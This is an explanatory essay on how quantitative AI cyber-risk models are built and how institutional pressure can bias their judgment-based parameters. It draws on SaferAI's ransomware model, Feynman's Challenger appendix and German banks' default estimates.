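# Keeping Institutional Pressure Out of the Numbers in AI Risk Models

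## Where the numbers in AI risk models come from

To build a quantitative risk model, people assign numbers to the steps that lead to a harm, then calculate how likely the harm is and how large it would be. In AI risk models, the harm may come from misuse, as when criminals use an AI system to break into a company's network, or from loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Each number used in the calculation is a parameter, such as how many attacks a criminal gang attempts in a year or the chance that one step of an attack succeeds. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace have used such models for decades, and researchers are now adapting them to AI.

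In AI risk models, nobody can look up most of the parameters, so someone has to supply them. That person often works for an organisation with a stake in the answer, or sits on a panel that such an organisation picked. A company may want to release a product, and a group that campaigns on AI risk may want the risk to look large. Either kind of pressure can change the result even if nobody alters the arithmetic. How much it can change the result depends on which parameters rest on judgment and how much those parameters affect the result.

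### The risk equation and its tools

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, compute risk as a product of three terms:

risk = frequency of initiating events × probability that the sequence completes × harm

If burglars try a shop twice a year, succeed one time in ten and take $5,000 each time they succeed, the risk is 2 × 0.1 × $5,000, or $1,000 a year. This is a long-run average, and in most years the shop loses nothing.

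The middle term usually stands for a chain of events. Engineers have two standard ways of drawing such a chain, fault trees and event trees, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies both to AI. To build a fault tree, an analyst starts from the outcome to avoid and works backwards to its causes, joining them with AND gates (every cause has to occur) and OR gates (any one is enough). To build an event tree, the analyst starts from an initiating event, such as the release of an AI model that can write very convincing phishing emails, and works forwards, asking a yes-or-no question at each stage, such as whether anyone adapts the model for attacks and whether existing defences catch those attacks. Each path through the tree ends in an outcome, from minor disruption to a widespread power failure.

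Under an AND gate, the analyst multiplies the probabilities, so two steps at 50% each give 25%. Under an OR gate, the analyst multiplies the chances of failure and subtracts the product from one, so two independent routes at 50% each give 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%.

Trees are poorly suited to causes that several branches share, and a Bayesian network handles these better. A Bayesian network is a diagram of events joined by arrows, in which each event's probability depends on the events that point to it. An attacker's skill can then raise the probability of several steps at once, and new evidence about one event changes the estimates for others.

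Monte Carlo simulation deals with uncertainty about the parameters. The analyst gives each parameter a range of values, some more likely than others. A computer draws one value for every parameter, calculates the result, and repeats this many thousands of times. The spread of results shows how uncertain the result is, given the ranges. The procedure cannot correct a range centred in the wrong place.

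### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, a research organisation, has made the most developed attempt to apply these tools to AI. In December 2025 it published its general method together with nine worked models of cyber attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes the nine models.

The first step is to choose scenarios, each of which specifies an attacker, a target and a method of attack. The team cut the 560 possible combinations to nine, ranging from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by the most capable states. They favoured attacks with a track record, dropped implausible ones, and kept only those where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. That last rule is reasonable for studying AI's effect, but it means that an average over the nine would overstate the effect on cybercrime as a whole.

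The team then split frequency into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year, because AI could raise either one. They split the probability of success into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 objectives that attackers pursue, such as getting into a network or moving from one machine to another. They kept a step only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail, and each step's probability assumes that the previous step succeeded. How finely to split the model is a judgment call. Murray and colleagues note that experts find narrow questions easier, and that narrow steps match up better with tests of AI systems. But a detailed model leaves out routes that an expert answering a broad question would have counted implicitly, and experts who picture different mechanisms can give numbers that don't describe a coherent attack when combined.

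The third step is the baseline, the level of risk when attackers have no useful AI. The team drew on historical rates, case studies and incident reports, and had an outside specialist review each model. To check that reviewers were really reading, the team altered three of the twelve probabilities sent to one reviewer, along with the written reasons for them. He objected to all three. This was a limited test, with only one reviewer and three planted errors, and the cyber paper acknowledges that a specialist who receives a finished model may drift towards the figures already in it.

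Fourth, the team picked indicators, which are measurable facts about an AI system that stand in for its effect on a parameter. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. Some indicators match their parameters only loosely. For the chance that a victim pays a ransom, the team chose Cybench, reasoning that its cryptography tasks give some idea of how good the attacker's encryption would be. They acknowledge that neither benchmark suits a negotiation.

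The fifth step is to estimate uplift, or how much AI increases the number of attackers, their success or the damage they do. No records of this exist, so the team used expert elicitation, which means asking people who know a subject for probability judgments. The team always asked what value a parameter would take if a given task were the hardest the AI system could solve and the attackers had full access to the system. Nine cybersecurity specialists answered for one scenario, and language models prompted to play specialists answered for the other eight.

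Finally, the team combined the answers by fitting a probability distribution to each best guess and its range, arranging the parameters in a Bayesian network, and running a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run takes all its values from a single expert, so that one person's pessimistic estimates for several steps are used together. The network is still simplified. In particular, the number of attackers does not depend on the chance of success, although one would expect an easier crime to attract more criminals.

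### One ransomware model, number by number

Murray and colleagues published the reasoning behind every baseline figure for one scenario. In it, gangs of about ten people rent ransomware from a larger criminal operator. They break into firms with 75 to 250 employees through unpatched software that faces the internet, then steal data, encrypt the firms' systems and demand money. The calculation is 10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

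| Parameter | Value used | 5th to 95th percentile | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 | Mostly judgment |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | Judgment |
| Chance that an attack succeeds technically | 6.4% | Set step by step | Judgment, informed by statistics on defences |
| Recovery cost per attack | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million | Survey of firms |
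| Share of victims who pay | 30% | 15% to 50% | Industry data |
| Average ransom per attack, counting those who pay nothing | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 | Survey and industry data, with adjustments |

The harm estimates have the strongest evidence. In a survey by the security company Sophos, firms of roughly the right size put their recovery costs at $638,000. Data on ransom payments from two companies, Chainalysis and Coveware, support a payment rate of about 30%. Choosing that rate still took judgment. Sophos found that 56% of victims had paid and got their data back, but the team set this figure aside, partly because the survey may have asked firms about their worst attack. The recovery cost also comes from a question about the most significant attack, so it is probably biased upward too.

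The number of gangs, by contrast, rests mostly on assumptions. The team began with LockBit, a ransomware operator that had 193 affiliates (the criminals who rent its tools) at its height. They assumed 150 affiliates for each of the three biggest operators and 50 for each of five others, which makes 700. They took about a third of these to be ten-person gangs and rounded to 200. They assumed that 40% of the gangs go after firms of this size, leaving 80, and that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, leaving 32. About 29% of break-ins start from a software vulnerability, which brings the count to roughly ten. The team's sources for the second 40% gave anything from 30% to 96% for related but differently defined quantities, and the team chose 40% because it was the most directly usable. Using 96% instead would raise the count from ten gangs to twenty-two.

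The team made three estimates of attempts per year. They got 150 from the working hours of a ten-person gang, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the income a gang needs to keep its members motivated. They settled on 200, giving more weight to the first estimate. The 350 is sensitive to two assumptions. The first is that about 10% of attempts succeed. The finished model has 6.4%, which would raise the estimate to about 550. The second is that one person succeeds three or four times a year. Some of the underlying figures count successes per affiliate, and an affiliate can be a whole gang. If those successes belong to a whole gang, the 350 would drop to about 35.

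The 6.4% comes from multiplying the probabilities of nine steps, each with a best guess between 50% and 90%. Two preparatory steps are treated as certain. Statistics inform these guesses. For instance, only 34% of medium-sized companies use multi-factor authentication, and 58% of backups fail when firms try to restore from them. But there is no such statistic for how often an attacker who has got in manages to run malicious code, so the team reviewed the evidence on antivirus and monitoring tools and assumed 50%, with a range from 20% to 90%.

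They also checked the model's total against Chainalysis's count of worldwide ransom payments, which was $813 million for 2024. If every ransomware criminal earned what the model implies, the worldwide total would be about $600 million a year. This comparison is a useful check on attempts, success rates and ransoms taken together, but not on the number of gangs, which cancels out. Four times as many gangs would take four times the money, but they would also make up four times as large a share of all the criminals, so the worldwide estimate would not change.

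### Coarse bands instead of point estimates

One response to foundations like these is to stop asking for exact figures. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. Probabilistic risk assessment is nuclear and aerospace engineers' term for modelling accident sequences and their likelihood. In the version for AI, assessors place likelihood and severity in wide bands, each covering about an order of magnitude, on the ground that precise probabilities need actuarial data that novel or very rare events do not supply. As Murray and colleagues describe it, the framework has a ten-level matrix of severity against likelihood and breaks likelihood into just three factors: the chance that the capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that harm follows from the misuse.

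SaferAI models a few attacks closely, while Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately put breadth first and would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. They have assessors work through a taxonomy of hazards that covers an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access to the world, and the parts of society it could affect.

Bands reflect how little anyone knows better than single figures do, and they make small errors matter less, since 4% and 6% may well fall in the same band. But someone still has to choose the band, and near its edge a slight change of opinion moves the rating by a whole level. Errors also still multiply. If assessors know each of three inputs only to within a factor of ten, they know the product only to within a factor of a thousand.

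### Comparing the result with a threshold

A model's output matters for a decision once someone has set a risk threshold, a level of risk or capability at which the decision must change. In a well-known example from aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

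For AI, Murray and colleagues propose to determine how the modelled scenario relates to the wider class of risk it represents, convert the general threshold into one for that scenario, find what safeguards would keep the risk below it, and then measure whether the actual safeguards are good enough. The first step requires estimating the scenario's share of the wider risk. Suppose a regulator tolerates $1 billion a year of damage from AI-assisted cybercrime. If ransomware against small firms accounts for a tenth of the damage, the threshold for that model is $100 million, and a result of $150 million fails. If it accounts for a fifth, the threshold is $200 million, and the same result passes.

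The result is also a distribution, so a rule has to specify which part of it counts. For the ransomware scenario with the best AI systems of October 2025, the estimates from language models gave a most likely loss of $103 million a year, with a 5th percentile of $9 million and a 95th of $1.75 billion. Rules based on the most likely value and on the 95th percentile could easily lead to opposite decisions. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers build the models, independent experts audit them and regulators make the comparison. They leave policymakers to decide how much risk to tolerate.

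For misuse, analysts can express AI's contribution as a change from a known baseline. Ransomware gangs, for example, existed before AI was useful to them. Loss of control has no such baseline, because an AI system has to exist before it can escape human control, so every parameter has to be an absolute estimate. A smaller version of this problem arises in the cyber models for attacks that nobody yet carries out, such as amateurs sabotaging a uranium processing plant. The baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero, and Murray and colleagues accept that choosing realistic values for the case with AI is then a different task from estimating a relative change.

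### What quantification is meant to gain

AI companies currently rely mostly on capability thresholds. If tests show that a model can do a specific dangerous thing, the company applies a specific set of safeguards. Touzet and colleagues object that a capability score can be an input to a risk model but not its output. The score doesn't account for how many people would use the capability, whom they would target, or what obstacles they would face. It also doesn't measure how much a safeguard reduces the harm, so a company can't use it to judge whether the safeguard is sufficient.

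A figure for expected harm would fill that gap and let decision-makers compare AI with better-studied dangers. People can also notice when it is wrong. If a model predicts ten times the damage and the damage does not rise, its builders have reason to recheck the parameters, whereas almost any outcome fits a forecast of a "significant" increase. Explicit numbers also let critics point to the one they dispute, as with the 40% above.

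Touzet and colleagues warn, however, that people tend to give numbers, especially precise ones, more weight than they deserve. SaferAI's team advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet, and think they are better suited to relative comparisons, such as which risks to deal with first. That seems right for the ransomware model, because the evidence is spread unevenly across it. The first three terms multiply to 128 successful attacks a year, and the last is $0.8 million per attack. The surveys and payment records are almost entirely evidence for the last term. Moving the recovery cost from the bottom of its range to the top raises the annual total from about $60 million to about $213 million. Doing the same with the number of gangs raises it from about $10 million to about $410 million. Those are the figures without AI, for which there is some historical evidence. The estimates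 of how AI would change them rest entirely on judgment because, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, no verifiable data connect a benchmark score with a change in any of the parameters.

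## What counts as motivated tuning

Motivated tuning means choosing a parameter, or the way of obtaining it, partly because of the result it will produce. When a parameter rests on judgment, an analyst can usually defend several different values. The analyst may choose among them out of habit, because of the last report they read, or because of the answer the model will give.

The definition includes "partly" because the wish for a particular result is rarely the only reason for choosing a number. The ransomware team gave a reason for choosing 40% from a wide range of figures. Suppose another analyst had the same reason and was also pleased with the result 40% produced. That would be motivated tuning if the same analyst, with the same evidence, would have chosen another figure had 40% produced an unwelcome result. Having a stake in the answer is not enough, since people with a stake often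 report what they would have reported anyway. The definition covers shifts in either direction, whether or not the person notices making them, and it applies even if the tuned number happens to be correct.

Analysts may still revise a model's parameters after seeing its result. If the ransomware team's total had been ten times too large compared with worldwide ransom payments, the team would have had good reason to revisit the parameters. The mismatch would have been evidence of an error, so the team would not have been changing numbers to get a preferred answer. Motivated tuning is harder to rule out when the team then chooses which parameters to change, because adjusting any of several could correct the total and the payment data don't show which to adjust.

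### Error, bias and lying

Plain mistakes are common in this kind of work, and analysts can make them without preferring any particular outcome. For example, an analyst who assumes a ransomware affiliate is one person when it is a gang will overestimate attempts tenfold.

Cognitive biases are more systematic than mistakes, but they too can affect someone with no stake in the answer. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* describes the standard example, anchoring, in which an expert picks a starting value and adjusts it for other information, but tends not to adjust it far enough. An expert who sees a baseline of 50% before estimating the figure with AI may well end up too near 50%, whoever pays for the work.

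Gilberto Montibeller and Detlof von Winterfeldt, in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (2015), distinguish cognitive biases, which come from faulty mental processes, from motivational biases, which arise when the desirability of an event, outcome or choice influences a judgment. Their examples of motivational bias include experts who give optimistic forecasts for an action they favour and contractors who underestimate costs to win a bid. Their definition does not require the person to be aware of the bias. *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, a health economics review, also includes both conscious and subconscious distortions from self-interest.

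Cognitive bias and motivated tuning can affect the same number. A team that wants a low result may open the discussion with a low figure so that the experts anchor on it. The two problems need different remedies. Asking experts for the lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess may reduce anchoring, but it does little about a person who wants a low answer.

Motivated tuning also differs from motivational bias. *EXPLICIT*, a study of remote expert elicitation for evaluating medical treatments, counts "impression management" as a motivational bias: experts who know little show high confidence to protect their public image. These experts may not care about the model's result, in which case they are biased but not tuning. The study also lists experts who answer to influence the outcome, whatever they believe, and they are tuning. Conversely, a manager who picks the panel with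 the result in mind is tuning without making any judgment about a parameter.

In some motivated tuning, analysts report values they do not believe, but much of it probably is not lying. An analyst who reads the evidence for a low value generously and the evidence for a high value sceptically can come to sincerely believe the low value. Questions designed to expose a liar would not reveal this bias, because the analyst believes the value they report.

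### Where it can enter

The most obvious place is the value itself, but the width of the range can matter as much. Murray and colleagues fit quantities such as the number of attackers with a distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the most likely number of gangs is 10 and the limits are 1 and 60, the mean is about 17. Lowering the upper limit to 30 brings the mean down to about 12, although the most likely number is still 10. A reviewer who checks only the most likely values would miss this change.

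An analyst can also lower the estimated risk through the structure of the model. Every additional step in a chain multiplies the result by a number no greater than one, so splitting a step in two and counting the same obstacle in both halves lowers the estimate. Murray and colleagues have a rule against this. They also leave out, for simplicity they say, the "leak" term that modellers normally add for routes to success that the model does not contain. The omission lowers the estimate, though nothing suggests that this was the reason for it. In *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a review of lessons from industrial disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues describe a less innocent version, in which organisations multiply component failure rates that somebody, often the manufacturer, has asserted to be low, and then ignore the risk because the product is tiny.

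The choice of scenarios can determine the result before anyone makes an estimate. In seven of SaferAI's nine cyber models, the best AI systems of the time raised the expected damage. A company that modelled only the other two could truthfully report that it had found no increase.

Choosing experts has a similar effect, and it is hard to separate from the ordinary difficulty of finding any. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine accepted. Specialists who already think AI matters for cyber attacks may be more willing to give up weeks of their time, but the acceptance rate alone is not enough to tell. The choice between human experts and experts simulated by language models is easier to assess. The models' probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their quantity estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. The team reported this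 and warned that the totals based on language models may be too low. Someone who collected both sets of estimates and kept only the more convenient one would have been tuning, even if they had recorded every answer accurately.

After the specialists answer, the analyst decides which answers to query. One of the nine specialists gave a value three times lower than the baseline, as though AI would hinder attackers, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. Both answers are worth querying. If the analyst queries only the answers that are inconvenient for the organisation, only errors in that direction get corrected.

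Choosing when to stop revising can also bias the result. Suppose a team re-estimates its model from scratch several times, and each estimate has a 30% chance of falling below the threshold. If the team stops at the first estimate that passes, it has a 76% chance of passing within four attempts (1 − 0.7⁴). Real rounds of revision are not independent, so the actual figure would be lower, but repeated attempts would still raise the chance of passing.

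Moving the risk threshold after the result is known has the same effect as moving the model's parameters, even though the threshold is not one of them. So does switching the comparison from the 95th percentile to the most likely value. The same pressure can affect a scenario's assumed share of the wider risk, which sets its threshold.

### How small shifts compound

Suppose that a model multiplies n parameters, x₁ to xₙ, to give a result R. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

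ln R = ln x₁ + ln x₂ + … + ln xₙ

Let s be the typical error (the standard deviation) in the logarithm of each of the n parameters. If the errors are independent and centred on zero, they partly cancel, and the typical error in ln R is s√n. If someone instead shifts the logarithm of every parameter in the same direction by a fraction k of s, the shifts don't cancel, and ln R moves by n·k·s. The ratio of this shift to the typical error in ln R is k√n, which grows with the number of parameters.

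If a model multiplies nine parameters, each typically wrong by a factor of two (s = ln 2, or about 0.69), and tuning lowers each by half its typical error (k = 0.5), each parameter falls by a factor of about 1.4. The result falls by a factor of e^(9 × 0.5 × 0.69), or about 23, while honest error would typically make it wrong by a factor of eight. If the correct figure is $1 billion a year, the tuned model gives $44 million.

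| Number of parameters | Typical honest error in the result | Effect of shifting every parameter by a factor of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factor of 2 | Factor of 1.4 |
| 4 | Factor of 4 | Factor of 4 |
| 9 | Factor of 8 | Factor of 23 |
| 16 | Factor of 16 | Factor of 256 |

A typical error of a factor of two is plausible. If we treat the ranges in the ransomware model as symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the typical error is a factor of about 1.8 for the number of attempts per gang and about three for the number of gangs.

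Murray and colleagues sent a reviewer a scenario with altered probabilities, after warning him that it might contain false values. They had raised the chance that an attacker gets malicious code to run from 50% to 85%, a factor of 1.7. The reviewer called this "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. They had also raised the chance of gaining administrator rights from 70% to 90%, a factor of 1.3, and he said only that this felt a little high too. He argued firmly against the third change, which cut the chance of collecting the victim's data from 90% to 25%, a factor of 3.6. One reviewer is very little evidence, but his reactions fit the idea that a moderate shift, such as a factor of 1.4, draws a mild comment at most when it has a plausible rationale. If the two upward changes had stood, together they would have more than doubled the expected damage.

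The calculation fits some parameters better than others. Cutting a probability from 90% to 64% would probably attract attention, and no probability can exceed 100%. In the ransomware model, the probabilities of the attack steps multiply to 6.4%, so treating every step as certain would raise the result at most about sixteenfold. There is no such limit on lowering the result, but someone who wants to raise it has to work mostly through quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. SaferAI's human experts disagreed most about these quantities.

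The effect of narrowing ranges also compounds across parameters. In the nine-parameter example, with errors that follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the 95th percentile of the result is about 31 times its median. Halving the typical error assigned to every parameter, without changing any best guess, reduces that to about 5.5 times. Under a rule based on the 95th percentile, the estimated risk would then fall by more than a factor of five because the experts' stated confidence had increased.

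A shift of this size can happen even if nobody distorts an estimate. Suppose that each of the nine estimates is either twice the true value or half of it, with equal chances. An analyst queries only the ones that are too high, and the experts correct them perfectly. About half of the estimates are now exactly right and the rest are still half what they should be, so the average shift is half the typical error. This again gives k = 0.5 and an expected fall by a factor of 23 on the logarithmic scale. With bell-shaped errors, the factor is about 12. Each correction makes its own estimate more accurate, so an auditor who checked the corrections one by one would approve them all.

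The derivation's weak point is its assumption that errors in the parameters are independent. People who overestimate one step often overestimate the others, and errors in different parameters can share a cause. Murray and colleagues give an important example. If evaluators fail to bring out what an AI system can do, every estimate that depends on the test scores will be too low. With nine parameters and a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the typical honest error in the result is a factor of about 46, more than the factor of 23 that tuning produced. So we can't conclude that someone tuned a model just because it turns out wrong by a factor of 23.

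Averaging over more experts does not remove either correlated honest errors or tuning. If nine experts err independently, the typical error of their average (on the logarithmic scale) is a third of one expert's. But if one organisation chose all nine because they lean the same way, averaging does not reduce that lean, and the narrower spread makes the answer look more reliable.

### The counterfactual test

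A practical way to look for motivated tuning is to ask of each value whether anyone would have questioned it if the result had fallen on the other side of the threshold. The same question applies to the choice of an expert or a scenario, and to the decision to stop adjusting the model.

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, trace several biases in social judgment to a failure to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. In one of their two experiments, people assessed new evidence on a contested social issue, and some were told to ask themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if its results had supported the other side. This reduced bias more than telling people to be fair and unbiased did. The experiment didn't test engineers judging parameters, but the finding is a reason to ask an analyst about a specific reversed case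 instead of making a general appeal for objectivity.

Motivated tuning is not always easy to identify. Suppose a company hires an expert known for her optimism about AI to estimate uplift, and she gives the same low numbers she would have given anyone, regardless of the result they produced. Her estimates are not motivated tuning, but the company's decision to hire her may be. If the company would have turned down an equally qualified pessimist, it chose how to obtain the parameter based on the result it wanted, and it is responsible for the tuning. There is no tuning if it hired her because she had the best forecasting record of the available candidates and would have hired a pessimist with the same record, even though the numbers are identical.

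Revisions after an incident are harder to judge. Suppose a team puts the chance of a certain kind of attack at 10% a year, with about as much confidence as ten years of records would justify. If the attack happens the next year, a standard Bayesian update (from one event in ten years to two in eleven) raises the estimate to about 18%. If the year is quiet, the estimate should fall to about 9%. The upward revision is correctly nine times as large as the downward one, because an attack was less expected and so carries more information. Applying the test therefore means asking whether a quiet year would have led to any revision at all, not whether the two revisions would be equal in size. Estimates will drift upwards if a team raises them after every incident but leaves them alone after quiet years, and downwards if it counts the quiet years but explains each incident away as a special case.

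An advocate who shades an estimate upward is also engaged in motivated tuning, even if his motive is public-spirited. Suppose he believes the chance of a catastrophe is 2% but writes 5%, because he expects companies to discount whatever he says or because he thinks preparing too little would be far worse than preparing too much. He fails the test because he would not have raised the estimate if 2% had already been over the threshold. He may be right that preparing too little is worse, but that is a reason to set a stricter threshold, where everyone can see the extra caution and argue about it. If he adds the margin to the parameter and a regulator also adds it to the threshold, the regulator unknowingly applies it twice.

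Openly cautious estimates differ from motivated tuning. Hahn and Harris (2014) point out that statisticians, who use "bias" in a technical sense, have a balanced view of when it might be good. A slightly biased estimator can have a smaller average squared error than an unbiased one if it varies less. An analyst might similarly use a pessimistic value for a badly understood step and say so. A reader can undo that choice, but can't undo the advocate's 5%. Declared caution still compounds, though. If nine multiplied parameters are each 1.4 times too high, the result is about 21 times too high, and probably few analysts who round up at every step intend that much.

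### Motives to overstate

Other groups besides advocates have a reason to want the risk to look large. Researchers who study a danger and charities that campaign on it, including organisations that build AI risk models, find it easier to raise money when others think the danger is serious. Security companies sell protection, and some of the best figures in the ransomware model come from a survey by one of them. Regulators are likely to be blamed more for a disaster they dismissed than for a precaution that proved unnecessary. Even an AI company can gain from a high estimate if the estimate makes its product sound powerful or supports rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet.

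Montibeller and von Winterfeldt also allow for a form of motivated tuning that doesn't involve money or position. Someone may raise the probability of an outcome simply because it is undesirable, thinking that a very bad event deserves a bigger number. Such a person may have no employer to please and would probably be surprised to be told they had a motive.

The pressures toward low and high estimates may not be equally common or equally strong. A company deciding on a release has its own product at stake, often controls the data and who sees them, and may have a deadline, whereas a campaign group usually works from outside. The balance could be different in a government advisory panel, or at an organisation that grew out of concern about AI. Whatever the balance, the same standard should apply in both directions, because if critics examine only the low estimates, they are checking only the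 results they don't want, and the estimate they end up accepting will be too high for the same reason that a company's would be too low.

### Whether anyone can observe a motive

One objection is that motives are invisible. The counterfactual test concerns something that did not happen, and the person best placed to answer it has a stake in the result. The concept also raises a fairness problem. Kroll and colleagues advise accident investigators to generally assume that the people who operated and managed the system acted in good faith and made the best judgments they could with the information they had. A concept that encourages mutual suspicion could also make experts less willing to give numbers at all.

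The objection seems right for a single parameter. If an analyst chose 40% and has a reason for it, no outsider can tell whether wanting a certain result also influenced the choice.

A pattern across many choices reveals more than a single choice does. Suppose a model required nine judgment calls, each with a defensible option on either side, and all nine lowered the result. If each had been equally likely to go either way, that would happen about once in 500 cases. Seven or more out of nine would happen about 9% of the time, which is weak grounds for a complaint. Even nine out of nine shows only that the choices lean one way, and a sincere optimist would produce the same pattern. The next step is to check whether the lean depends on who has a stake in the result. For example, the same people might give higher numbers for a competitor's system, or experts without a connection to the company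 might differ from those with one.

Procedures are easier to check than motives because they leave records. A log of queries might show that the analyst sent back fifteen of the twenty answers that raised the result but only three of the twenty that lowered it. Dated versions show whether the threshold changed before or after the first full run. An outsider can criticise either problem without accusing anyone of a motive, and the team can fix it without admitting to one. Some of the teams found this way will have had innocent reasons, but the one-sided checking will still have distorted their results.

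A log of revisions won't reveal motivated tuning if an expert adjusts his estimate before recording it. The ransomware calculation multiplies four numbers, which an expert can do in his head. If he knows the threshold, he can work out the tipping value, at which the result crosses it, then give an estimate on the side he prefers and never revise it. Only a comparison with people who have a different stake, or none, might reveal the bias, and it is more likely to do so for a group of experts than for one.

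## What pressure has done to risk numbers in other industries

In spaceflight, banking and health economics, people with different stakes in the result have estimated the same or similar quantities, and investigators have compared their estimates. Some of these comparisons separate the effect of motive from honest disagreement much better than others.

### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and NASA's managers gave the very low ones. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched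 a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The managers' figure did not come from flight records. The official in charge of range safety had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA set this record aside because those rockets had carried no people. In a 1985 safety analysis for missions with a plutonium power supply, it argued that for a manned vehicle the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0", and that manned programmes relied on engineering judgment instead of numerical probabilities. Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also pointed out that the engineers' judgment was far from the managers'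 figure.

The estimates for the Shuttle's main engines show that the split was not simply between engineers and managers:

| Who estimated the chance of engine failure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer who consulted for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA engineers at the Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

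Feynman made his own rough calculation. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He allowed for one more unforeseen failure in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission takes about 500 seconds, so the risk is 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before counting known but unfixed faults. The estimates in the table fall as the estimator's stake in the programme rises, as one would expect if that stake influenced them. But Feynman gathered some of his information in informal interviews, there was only one independent engineer, and the people he asked may not all have meant the same thing by failure.

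Feynman's account of the engine's turbine blades is closer to motivated tuning as defined above. NASA's original rule was that two sample engines had to run without failure for twice as long as the period it wanted to certify. When blades cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, which removed the factor of two. Officials also argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, by which definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman noted that keeping the limit high mattered because Challenger was due to fly with an engine that would be very close to it by the end of the flight. The officials argued that inspections between flights would catch cracks if they grew slowly, and that three engines had run for a long time with cracked blades without losing a blade. Feynman accepted that this might be true, but doubted that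 anyone knew it well enough.

He suggested that the managers may have given their figure to assure the government of success and keep the money coming, or that they may have sincerely believed it because they barely communicated with their engineers. He did not choose between these explanations, and the evidence he had does not settle the question.

Later flights showed that the estimate of 1 in 100 was closer to the truth than 1 in 100,000. The Shuttle flew 135 missions and lost two. The probability of two or more losses would be about 39% if the chance of loss were 1 in 100 per flight, but only about one in a million if it were 1 in 100,000. Before Challenger, the flight record was little help. All 24 earlier missions had returned, which would happen 79% of the time even if the chance of loss were 1 in 100. The useful warnings were partial failures, such as the erosion of the rubber seals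 in the boosters, but officials took the flights that survived such erosion as evidence of safety.

The same appendix offers a counterexample in the programmers who wrote the Shuttle's flight software. They worked to the same launch schedule, but Feynman found no gradual lowering of standards among them. A separate team tested each release as a hostile customer would, and everyone treated any error it found as very serious. Pressure from above is evidently not enough by itself to degrade the numbers.

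### Banks that estimate their own risk

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb losses first. Capital is expensive, so banks generally prefer to hold less of it. Since 2007, international rules known as Basel II have let large banks use their own models to help determine how much capital they need. The main input is the probability of default, the chance that a given borrower will default within a year. A bank that estimates a lower probability needs less capital.

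*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares default estimates that affected a bank's capital requirements with estimates that didn't. In Germany, 45 banks adopted an approach that based capital requirements on their own estimates, but supervisors had to approve their models one portfolio at a time, and the changeover could take up to five years. In the meantime, each bank had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others whose requirements did not. A firm that borrowed from two of these banks could have one loan of each kind. The probability of default is a property of the firm, not the loan, so both banks should have reported about the same number.

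They did not. For the same firm in the same year, the estimate was 22% to 29% lower where it affected the bank's capital. For a typical loan, correcting an error of that size would raise the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. Behn and colleagues also compared the estimates that counted with actual defaults, using 237,985 observations of loans up to 2012:

| Probability of default the bank reported | Actual defaults as a multiple of the reported figure | Capital per €100 of unsecured lending, using reported figures | The same, using actual defaults |
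|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Across all these loans, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more.

Part of the pattern in the table would appear even if every bank were honest. Sorting loans by the reported estimate puts many loans whose estimates are too low by accident into the bottom group, so defaults there will exceed the estimates. Honest errors should also put many loans whose estimates are too high into the top group, which would push defaults below the estimates, but defaults exceeded the estimates there as well. The comparison within the same firm and year avoids this problem, so it is better evidence.

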